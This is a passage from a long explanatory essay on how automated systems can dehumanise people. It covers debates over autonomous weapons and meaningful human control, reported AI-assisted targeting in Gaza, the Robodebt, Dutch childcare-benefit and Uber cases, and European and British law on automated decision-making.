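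The philosopher Peter Asaro gave the argument a legal form in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He starts from the rights to life and due process, which others may override only under limited conditions. He argues that a human must judge whether those conditions hold, and concludes that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has found the killing legitimate "in each and every case". Letting a weapon kill without that judgement would breach the duty even if the weapon always picked lawful targets. Asaro adds that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about eviction, deportation and healthcare.

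Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that they are not alive, and so cannot understand or respect the value of a human life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Symons's *Banning killer robots* quotes Bonnie Docherty, also of Human Rights Watch, who applies this objection to all targets, "whether civilians or soldiers".

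No improvement in software could satisfy Human Rights Watch's objection. Asaro objects to the missing judgement, so a careless human could fail his test too. But it is unclear what human judgement would have given the conscript. A sniper owes him no hearing and may lawfully shoot him while he eats. At most, the sniper might have held fire. George Orwell wrote that when he fought in the Spanish Civil War, he once chose not to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. The drone would spare such a man only if somebody had thought of the case when writing the profile.

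### Mines, gunners and Arkin's robots

An antipersonnel mine has about the simplest target profile possible, a weight on a plate, and it does not recognise anyone's humanity either. Gisel counts mines among the autonomous weapons that have existed for decades. Most states have banned them, but mainly because they keep maiming civilians long after a war ends. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that mines violate dignity too, though this would mean that the wrong is much older than artificial intelligence. The ICRC's proposal fits this reply, since it would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and only restrict those, such as missile defences, that target objects.

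Artillery is a harder case for supporters of the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a wood knows nothing about the individuals in it, and the shell cannot tell them apart. Asaro could reply that a person has at least judged this attack, at this place and time, to be justified. That does distinguish shelling from an attack by an autonomous drone, but the judgement is about shelling the wood, and nobody has considered the individual soldiers in it. Kahn (2022), who calls Asaro's position "Prohibitionism", argues that its supporters have struggled to find a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but argues that other weapons do too. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

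Other critics, among them the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, doubt that a human killer treats the victim any better. The conscript loses his life just the same if a bomber crew kills him, and a soldier who kills out of hatred shows him more contempt than a drone can. Human involvement is not enough to protect dignity. In the German case of the hijacked aircraft, the court objected even though a minister would have given the order and a pilot would have fired.

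In reply, defenders claim only that a human decision is necessary, and they say the wrong lies in how someone decided to kill rather than in what the victim felt. This is coherent, and it resembles the complaint of a guilty man convicted without a trial, but that man had a right to a trial. The laws of war give a conscript no comparable right to individual consideration, and armies that use artillery do not normally offer it. The argument therefore works only if the conscript has a moral claim that goes beyond those laws, and it would then condemn much of ordinary warfare.

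The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is certain, and that it will not shoot out of panic or revenge. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Heyns conceded much of this, writing that robots do not rape, would not torture unless someone programmed them to, and could keep a digital record that made their actions easier to scrutinise than those of soldiers.

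If soldiers clearing a town would kill forty civilians and robots would kill fifteen, banning the robots would result in twenty-five more civilian deaths. The German court's ruling does not settle whether to ban them, because it barred the state from killing the passengers at all. Here the army will attack the town either way, and the ban determines whether soldiers or robots do the killing.

Heyns argued that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide, no level of performance can make it right. Anyone who accepts that must accept the twenty-five deaths. He also questioned whether the choice would look like this in practice. War often requires people to read intentions and understand a wider situation, which he thought robots did badly. And if a government can fight without losing its own soldiers, it may fight more often, so the alternative to sending robots may be to send nobody.

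*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) challenges Arkin's assumption that removing emotion makes killing more humane. It argues that the case for humane machines relies on an idealised picture of them, and that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets. Official authorisation and routine already weaken moral restraint in organised killing, and autonomous weapons strengthen both. This is a serious worry about what armies would become. But like the point about more frequent wars, it is a prediction that evidence about actual armies could count against, unlike the claim that the conscript was owed a human decision, which no evidence could refute.

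### Meaningful human control

Campaigners needed a demand that states could write into a treaty, and the British organisation Article 36 supplied one in 2013 with the phrase "meaningful human control". Its reasoning was that almost nobody would accept a weapon under no human control at all, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. In a 2016 paper it set out what control requires:

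- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the place of use
- human judgement in good time, with a chance to intervene
- accountability

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2018), in *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, observe that the campaign's focus moved from banning the weapons to requiring this kind of control. They do not consider the shift radical, because earlier arguments against the weapons support very strict readings of the requirement.

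In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined meaningful human control more exactly, using two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the conscript drops his rifle and raises his hands, the drone must break off its attack. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system, who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

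Neither condition requires anyone to approve a particular strike. If a drone reliably spared the wounded and the surrendering, and its commander understood it well, it might be under meaningful human control in this sense, but using it would still breach Asaro's duty. A state could therefore sign a treaty based on tracking and tracing and go on using weapons that he considers an offence to human dignity.

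### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Under the definition, control can also be lacking when a person approves every strike. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender rated people there from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. The army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he had spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The air force often bombed these men at home, with their families.

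The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. This contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender did. The two accounts of the checks could both be true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did.

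If the officers were right, Lavender was decision support rather than an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and pilots dropped the bombs. The officer was in much the same position as the retailer's recruiter, and his approval was close to the button-pressing that Article 36 had in mind. The tracking condition is not met either. The most important moral reason against bombing a man is that he is not a fighter, and checking his sex could not reveal that. The tracing condition may well be met, however, because the commanders who adopted the lists knew roughly how often the lists were wrong. Twenty seconds spent confirming a target's sex is hardly the "considered and informed decision" that Asaro asks for before anyone takes a life.

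The pressure on reviewers has not eased since. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, states that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war in Iran. That is an average of about one target every minute and a half, although many teams can work at once. A treaty covering only weapons that fire without human approval would not apply to this kind of targeting.

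### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

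Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Russia delayed the meeting from the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Antena 3 also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as favouring a non-binding agreement, but says European and NATO states in general, along with China and Iran, supported or were open to a new protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

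The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Government experts will recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States also have to decide which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. Some observers want to move the negotiations out of the convention to a forum without a veto, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008.

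The experts already have a text to start from, which an earlier group finished in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law. But some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening it, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, where an argument about dignity would naturally fit. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which make up most of what Article 36 and the two philosophers meant by control. A government could accept this text and still maintain that an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds is exercising human control.

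## The view that organisations dehumanise, whether or not they use machines

People who blame organisations for dehumanisation start from decisions about how work is managed. If an officer spends only twenty seconds approving a target, for example, it is probably because somebody has decided how many targets he must get through. Armies, factories and welfare offices treated people as numbers long before they had computers. On this view, they did so because of what their managers wanted and rewarded, and because the people affected had little power to resist. Those who hold this view would expect an organisation that replaced its software with clerks, and changed nothing else, to treat people much as before.

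### Weber's official and Bauman's

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described modern administration as work that salaried officials do from files and under written rules, without regard for the particular person. He called it "dehumanised", partly as praise, because he thought a bureaucracy works better the more it keeps love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. A clerk who ignores a claimant's tears will also ignore her accent, her surname and any bribe she offers. But Weber also dreaded a society in which people were only cogs in a bureaucratic machine.

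Some defenders of automation go further and say that software can treat people better than officials do. A recruiter may dislike foreign names or be more generous before lunch, while software applies the same rule every time. Huq makes a similar point about the claimant who would rather deal with an impersonal machine than a hostile stranger. But consistency helps people only if the rule is a good one.

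In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman examined officials who apply a terrible rule well. He argued that most people in a long chain of command never see what their orders do to anyone, and would find it hard to imagine. Their superiors judge them on how well they do their own part of the job, so moral standards become irrelevant to "the technical success of the bureaucracy". In *No Dehumanising Tech*, the programmer Laura Nolan applies this argument to her own profession. She notes that the engineers who build a welfare system are usually even further from its effects than senior managers, and that employers judge them on whether the code works and runs fast. But she also blames the software. She thinks engineers often build rigid systems that treat many individuals worse than the older offices did, because their staff could make exceptions.

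Nolan's last point implies that automation has an effect of its own. One way to test this is to ask whether the harm in cases examined by courts or official inquiries would have happened without the software.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduce the commission's account of the method. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the recipient had declared to the welfare department. If the figures differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why. If she did not reply or could not explain the difference, the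 software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and counted an overpayment for every fortnight in which this average exceeded the income limit.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the A$13,000 her employer paid her comes to A$500 a fortnight. If the income limit is A$300, the government seems to have overpaid her in every fortnight when she was earning nothing. An expert who reported to the commission wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

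The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. At that rate, the work would have taken more than forty years. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers spoke to recipients, read their files and could require employers to supply records. They sometimes averaged people's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The department wanted the new scheme to run with as little human involvement as possible because its forecast savings depended on this. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the department calculated and notified debts during the scheme's online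 phase. A whistleblower at the welfare agency said officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

A recipient who wanted to object had to show what she had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had warned her to keep her payslips. If she could not, she owed the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty, and the department could take it from her benefits or her tax refund.

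Officials chose Robodebt's calculation, which is simple enough to do on paper. They went ahead even though their pilot's results implied that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably wrong. Some later deceived the Ombudsman about whether the scheme was lawful. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina blames the failure on people's poor judgement about what the machine could do. But the commission, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

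These two judgements are compatible. A department of clerks could have sent unlawful bills to thousands of people a year. To reach hundreds of thousands, it would have needed far more clerks than the savings could justify, and some of them would have phoned an employer and found that the bill was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to score how likely applications were to contain inaccuracies. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned partly from experience and used Dutch citizenship as an input. Applicants without it got higher risk scores. When the model selected a parent, the office suspended her payments and a civil servant, who could not see why the score was high, reviewed her application by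 hand.

The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and 42,000 people had come forward as victims by June 2021. Unlike the staff at the Australian department, its civil servants had a great deal of power. They could label a parent a fraudster however small her mistake, and a missing signature on a nursery contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid her. If a parent with that label had to repay more than €3,000, the office assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her pay in instalments. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

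One mother had to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). When she and her husband fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

Accusing someone of fraud normally means holding her responsible for what she did. But the Dutch tax office inferred a parent's intentions from the size of her debt, which shows nothing about what she did or meant. Reinier van Zutphen, the National Ombudsman, told a parliamentary inquiry that "the government sees the citizen as a fraudster" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023).

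Most of this could have happened without the model. The government had adopted its harsh approach to benefit fraud by 2011, two years before the model came into use, and the repayment rules applied no matter how the office came to suspect someone. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the algorithm. The first parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020).

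The second inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024, roughly "blind to people and justice"), blamed badly drafted laws, budget cuts and administrative courts that knew how devastating the policy was and ignored it. It also blamed an incentive that would have distorted the work of any office. Money recovered from parents counted towards the business case for looking for fraud, which encouraged officials to look for it even where there was none. The committee also criticised the government's use of data, writing that the government had forgotten "there is a human being behind every piece of personal data", but this was one finding among many.

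The model changed which parents the office investigated. Officials could have singled out foreigners without it, and some might have. The model did so systematically, and the civil servant who opened the file could not see that citizenship had raised the score. This counts against the expectation that software will be fairer than officials.

They might reply that an engineer can delete an input from a model but not a prejudice from an official's mind. That is true, but somebody has to know the input is there, and the tax office kept parents, journalists and politicians from finding out how the model worked. Deleting the input may also not be enough, because a self-learning model can derive much the same information from a postcode.

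### Uber's risk team

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three disputes between drivers and the ride companies Uber and Ola. One involved four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software with dozens of rules had flagged the drivers, but that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision under a protocol that required them to consider other facts as well. A lower court had accepted this as human intervention in 2021, but the appeal court overturned that finding, as Fountain Court Chambers note.

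The appeal judges found that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome for three of the drivers. They also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the review by a team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the three decisions as fully automated. The fourth driver was given a personal interview before Uber closed his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

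Uber had told all four drivers that its decision was final, and its messages to three of them did not specify what they had done, so they had to go to court to find out. The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and the weight of each. He regrets that the court confined this duty to fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can also be crucial when a person formally decides. Uber was slow to comply. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that six months later a court set penalties of that amount in favour of two drivers, because Uber had mostly given them more information about the human review.

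A minicab owner could always sack a driver on a rumour, and the dismissal figures from Australia suggest that human managers often get such decisions wrong. Uber said that two people considered every case, but if the court was right, they made almost no difference. They worked in a different country from the drivers and never spoke to them, which is the kind of distance Bauman had in mind. But no minicab owner could have checked every trip by every driver for suspicious patterns, so without the software Uber would probably not have suspected some of these drivers. The same software flagged the fourth driver, but the court reached a different conclusion about him because someone had talked to him.

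In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over a different practice, in which the company's systems deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, specifies that the systems deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, and Uber has since stopped the practice. Toby Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations, said it would appeal, and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

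### What automation added

Nolan describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers used a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain undocumented immigrants. After a change in 2017, the tool recommended detention for every one of them. Officers could override the recommendation, but few did, and the number of detentions rose steeply. Because the tool made the same recommendation for everyone, it was no longer assessing individuals, and the agency could have issued the same policy as a written instruction.

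The memo might still have affected officers differently from the tool. Officers know that a memo is an order, but they may assume that a recommendation next to somebody's name is based on that person's circumstances. Nolan gives no figures, however, and does not separate the effect of the tool from that of a tougher government policy.

Both benefit schemes made people prove that they owed nothing, though the state would normally have to prove the debt. Officials can do this without computers, as the Dutch officials who ignored parents' questions showed, but automation makes it much cheaper. If an officer must spend an afternoon establishing a small debt, the department has a reason to drop doubtful cases. That reason disappears when software can raise the debt at almost no cost. The recipient then has to find old payslips to disprove it.

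Speed is a less convincing explanation, because the people in charge of Robodebt had plenty of time to stop it. A fast system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone has dealt with the first complaint, while clerks would take years to make as many. But by early 2017 criticism of Robodebt was, in the Royal Commission's word, "deafening", and the scheme continued for more than two years after that.

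The Dutch committee recommended a right to personal contact with the government, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable recipients. But the Dutch parents were already dealing with an office staffed by civil servants. Contact helps only if the official is willing to answer and has the power to change something, and both depend on the organisation.

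Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decision-making, while 13 concern government lawyers and the handling of legal advice. These numbers do not measure how much each cause contributed, but they indicate how much the commission thought had gone wrong outside the software. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that even the reforms that followed, which protect individual rights better, did little about the structural causes. The organisational view explains well why officials started these schemes and kept them going, but is less good at explaining how Robodebt reached so many people.

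### Accurate systems with good aims

In the two benefit schemes, the state made serious errors while trying to save money, and the court never established that Uber's accusations were correct. None of these cases shows what happens when a well-meaning organisation uses an accurate system. In a philosophical essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, van der Gun and Guest (2024) argue that even then people may suffer "non-intentional dehumanisation", a harmful side effect of technology that achieves a desirable goal perfectly.

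The argument starts from Martin Heidegger, who thought modern technology leads people to see the world, including one another, as a stock of resources to use. Van der Gun and Guest think AI builds this attitude into a device. Someone must reduce people to data before a system can compare them, and the system then maximises one measured quality and disregards the rest. Their best example is an electronic health record that helps doctors diagnose a patient using data from similar patients. More patients may get better, and nobody intends any harm. But the doctor's advice now depends more on a group of similar people and less on the individual, whereas a stethoscope brings the doctor closer to the patient.

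They call this a denial of humanness, and distinguish it from a deprivation, in which the technology makes someone's own experience poorer. Managers who replace their staff with machines may have nobody left to talk to. An applicant selected by an algorithm may feel her success is hollow because she has not convinced anyone of her abilities. Even the woman the retailer hired after its software scored her at 90 might therefore have a complaint.

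If van der Gun and Guest are right, reforming an organisation's goals and incentives will not be enough. Someone who blames organisations could answer that paper forms dehumanised people too. A form with one box for income reduces a claimant to her income, and van der Gun and Guest accept that their account also holds for other technologies. But a clerk can read a letter pinned to the form and act on it. Robodebt's software could not, because it followed fixed rules that the Royal Commission called "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Language models can now read the letter too, which narrows the difference between clerks and software, though the models' owners still choose what the system should maximise.

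The essay also accepts that algorithms can avoid human bias and inconsistency, and that a surgeon may help a patient by thinking of her as a machine to repair. According to the essay, it is hard to say whether the harm is still unintentional when a company knows about it and replaces its workers anyway to save money. That seems more like a decision than a side effect, and the managers are then to blame, much as Bauman would have said. The idea of non-intentional dehumanisation therefore applies best to harm that an organisation has not yet noticed. The essay contains no new data, so experiments, such as those that compare human managers with algorithmic ones, are still needed to test whether accurate systems make people see others as less human.

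## The view that human oversight is the remedy, and what the law requires

People who see human oversight as the remedy for dehumanisation want everyone to get at least what the fourth Uber driver got, which was an interview with a person before the company closed his account. They accept that software will go on scoring and sorting people, but they want someone involved who has the knowledge, authority and opportunity to disagree with it.

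### What an overseer can add

A person can notice a case that the software's designers did not foresee. A recruiter could find out with one phone call why the applicant left her job after five months, just as one conscientious person found the mistake in Catherine Taylor's background check.

A person can also listen and decide on the spot that something unexpected matters. Language models can now do much the same, but supporters of human oversight would add that only a person can answer for the decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) cites Lazcoz and De Hert for the view that human intervention helps hold organisations accountable for their automated decisions. If a named recruiter signs the rejection, the applicant or a court can ask them why.

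Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system. This should be whoever monitors the overall results, provided they are senior enough to switch it off.

Levitina supports oversight but warns that reviewers bring their own prejudices and may trust the software too much or too little. She wants organisations to assess reviewers' competence, and even their moral character, because unchecked oversight could leave the people it should protect worse off. Legislators were less cautious and required human involvement by law long before researchers had much evidence on whether it works.

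### From France in 1978 to Article 22

The legal rule goes back to a law on computing, files and freedoms that the French parliament passed in January 1978, after an outcry over a plan to link the government's files on its citizens. The law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public offices and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also gave people the right to learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

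The word "sole" has caused difficulty ever since, because a firm can try to comply by adding almost anything to the profile, including approval from an employee who always agrees with it.

The European Union adopted a similar rule in its data protection directive of 1995. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate things such as their performance at work or their creditworthiness. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. One of its examples was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test.

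The directive let a firm automate the decision to enter into a contract if the person got the contract she had asked for. The woman the retailer hired on a score of 90 would therefore have had no grounds for complaint. A firm that automatically turned someone down had to provide safeguards, such as letting her give her point of view.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 has a similar structure. It applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Levitina notes that the article is worded as an individual right but operates as a general prohibition. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention,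 express their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the rule covers a retailer whose software sends the rejections itself. Whether it also covers a retailer whose recruiter approves each rejection depends on what counts as human involvement. Under guidelines European regulators issued in 2017, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider other information besides the software's output. The recruiter has the authority but looks only at the score, so the law treats the rejection as fully automated.

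The retailer would then need one of the exceptions. Consent is doubtful, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. The retailer might argue that automation was necessary for a contract, since the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may be unable to draw up a shortlist without fully automated sifting. But one recruiter could read four hundred files in about 33 hours, at five minutes each, so the argument would probably fail and the retailer would have broken the law.

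Levitina points out that a firm that claims human involvement may conclude that it need not tell people about the automation, and people can't challenge a process they don't know about. She proposes treating the software and the reviewer as parts of a single decision and always informing people about both.

### Two rulings on credit scores

Many firms buy their scores from another company, which makes it less clear who decides. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case, *SCHUFA*, on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

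The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's step had counted as the decision, the borrower would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was produced and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

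If the retailer bought its scores from a vendor, the vendor may therefore have made an automated decision when it calculated the score of 31. The fact that a recruiter made the final decision would be a weak defence. But "draws strongly" is vague. Suppose a recruiter reads every file for ten minutes and still agrees with the score 95 times out of 100. The score may have swayed the recruiter, or the score and the recruiter's own judgement of accountants may both be accurate. The Court gave no way to tell which.

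In the other ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because people cannot readily understand either. The Court suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

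The rejected applicant could learn a lot from an explanation of this kind. She would see that she would have been rejected even without the 15-point deduction for the short job and the late-night form, because her score would have been 46, still below the cut-off of 50. But the ruling only requires companies to explain their criteria, not to justify them.

The Court based this right on the GDPR's rules about automated decisions, so the applicant's claim to it also depends on the recruiter's sign-off failing the test. Oddly, the retailer has to tell her less about the software if the recruiter reads her file more carefully.

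### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have loosened Article 22. The article would have listed the conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A firm could also have treated automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The retailer could then have claimed that automation was necessary even though one recruiter can read four hundred files in a week.

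The Council, which represents the member states, was unenthusiastic. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The question of contracts stayed open for longer, and the Council's compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still contained a passage on when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. In June a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland held up the whole text, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not*.

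The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the changes the Council wants to the GDPR and lists none to Article 22. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). For now, Article 22 and the two rulings on credit scores still apply.

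### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed this part of it further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to add detail, including on what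 counts as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO wants human involvement to be active rather than token, and expects reviewers to be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, because the designers finish before there is a real applicant to decide about. The consultation closed on 29 May. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will withdraw the older guidance once the new text is final. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

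The recruiter's few seconds of review would fail this test too. In the EU, the retailer would probably have to change its process, but in Britain it could carry on if it offered the safeguards. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* sets out two options for employers: admit that they make automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or make the human involvement meaningful. A retailer with four hundred files to clear may well find the first option cheaper.

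Martini and Nink think an authority respects a person's dignity if she has an adequate way to defend herself, so they might be content with the British arrangement. But it is up to the applicant to object after the rejection, and Orwat's doubt about how many people will do so applies here too.

Inside Privacy also reports that, under the draft, a system that only applies rules already set by a human does not make a "decision" in the ICO's sense, and gives the example of accepting or declining payment cards by type. This exclusion could cause problems, because a retailer might claim it for a published scorecard with fixed points, and a government might claim it for a scheme like Robodebt.

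Many British employers seem to be in the retailer's position. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on recruitment, which it published on the same day as the draft. Many described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved in the decisions. These employers volunteered, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

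This finding casts doubt on some figures in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, though the figure was 10 per cent among large firms. The ICO infers that many other systems keep some human involvement. But firms classify their own systems, and the recruitment report shows that their classifications can be unreliable. The same caution applies to the finding that 84 per cent of organisations using AI say they check its outputs. In financial services, 55 per cent of AI applications involved automated decision-making but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous, so the firms were clearly using "automated decision-making" more loosely than its legal definition allows.

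### The AI Act, duty by duty

Whether Article 22 and its British successor apply depends on what a person did in a particular case. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the conditions under which people oversee "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 14 applies to the provider, which develops the system, and Article 26 to the deployer, which uses it.

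| Duty | The retailer and its recruiter |
|---|---|
| **Article 14, provider** | |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context | A screen that shows only the number 31 would be hard to defend |
| Enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits and to detect anomalies | The vendor must explain, for example, how the software handles gaps between jobs |
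| Enable them to stay aware of automation bias | A warning and some training might be enough |
| Enable them to interpret the output correctly | The recruiter must know what a score of 31 predicts |
| Enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output | The option next to the reject button does this |
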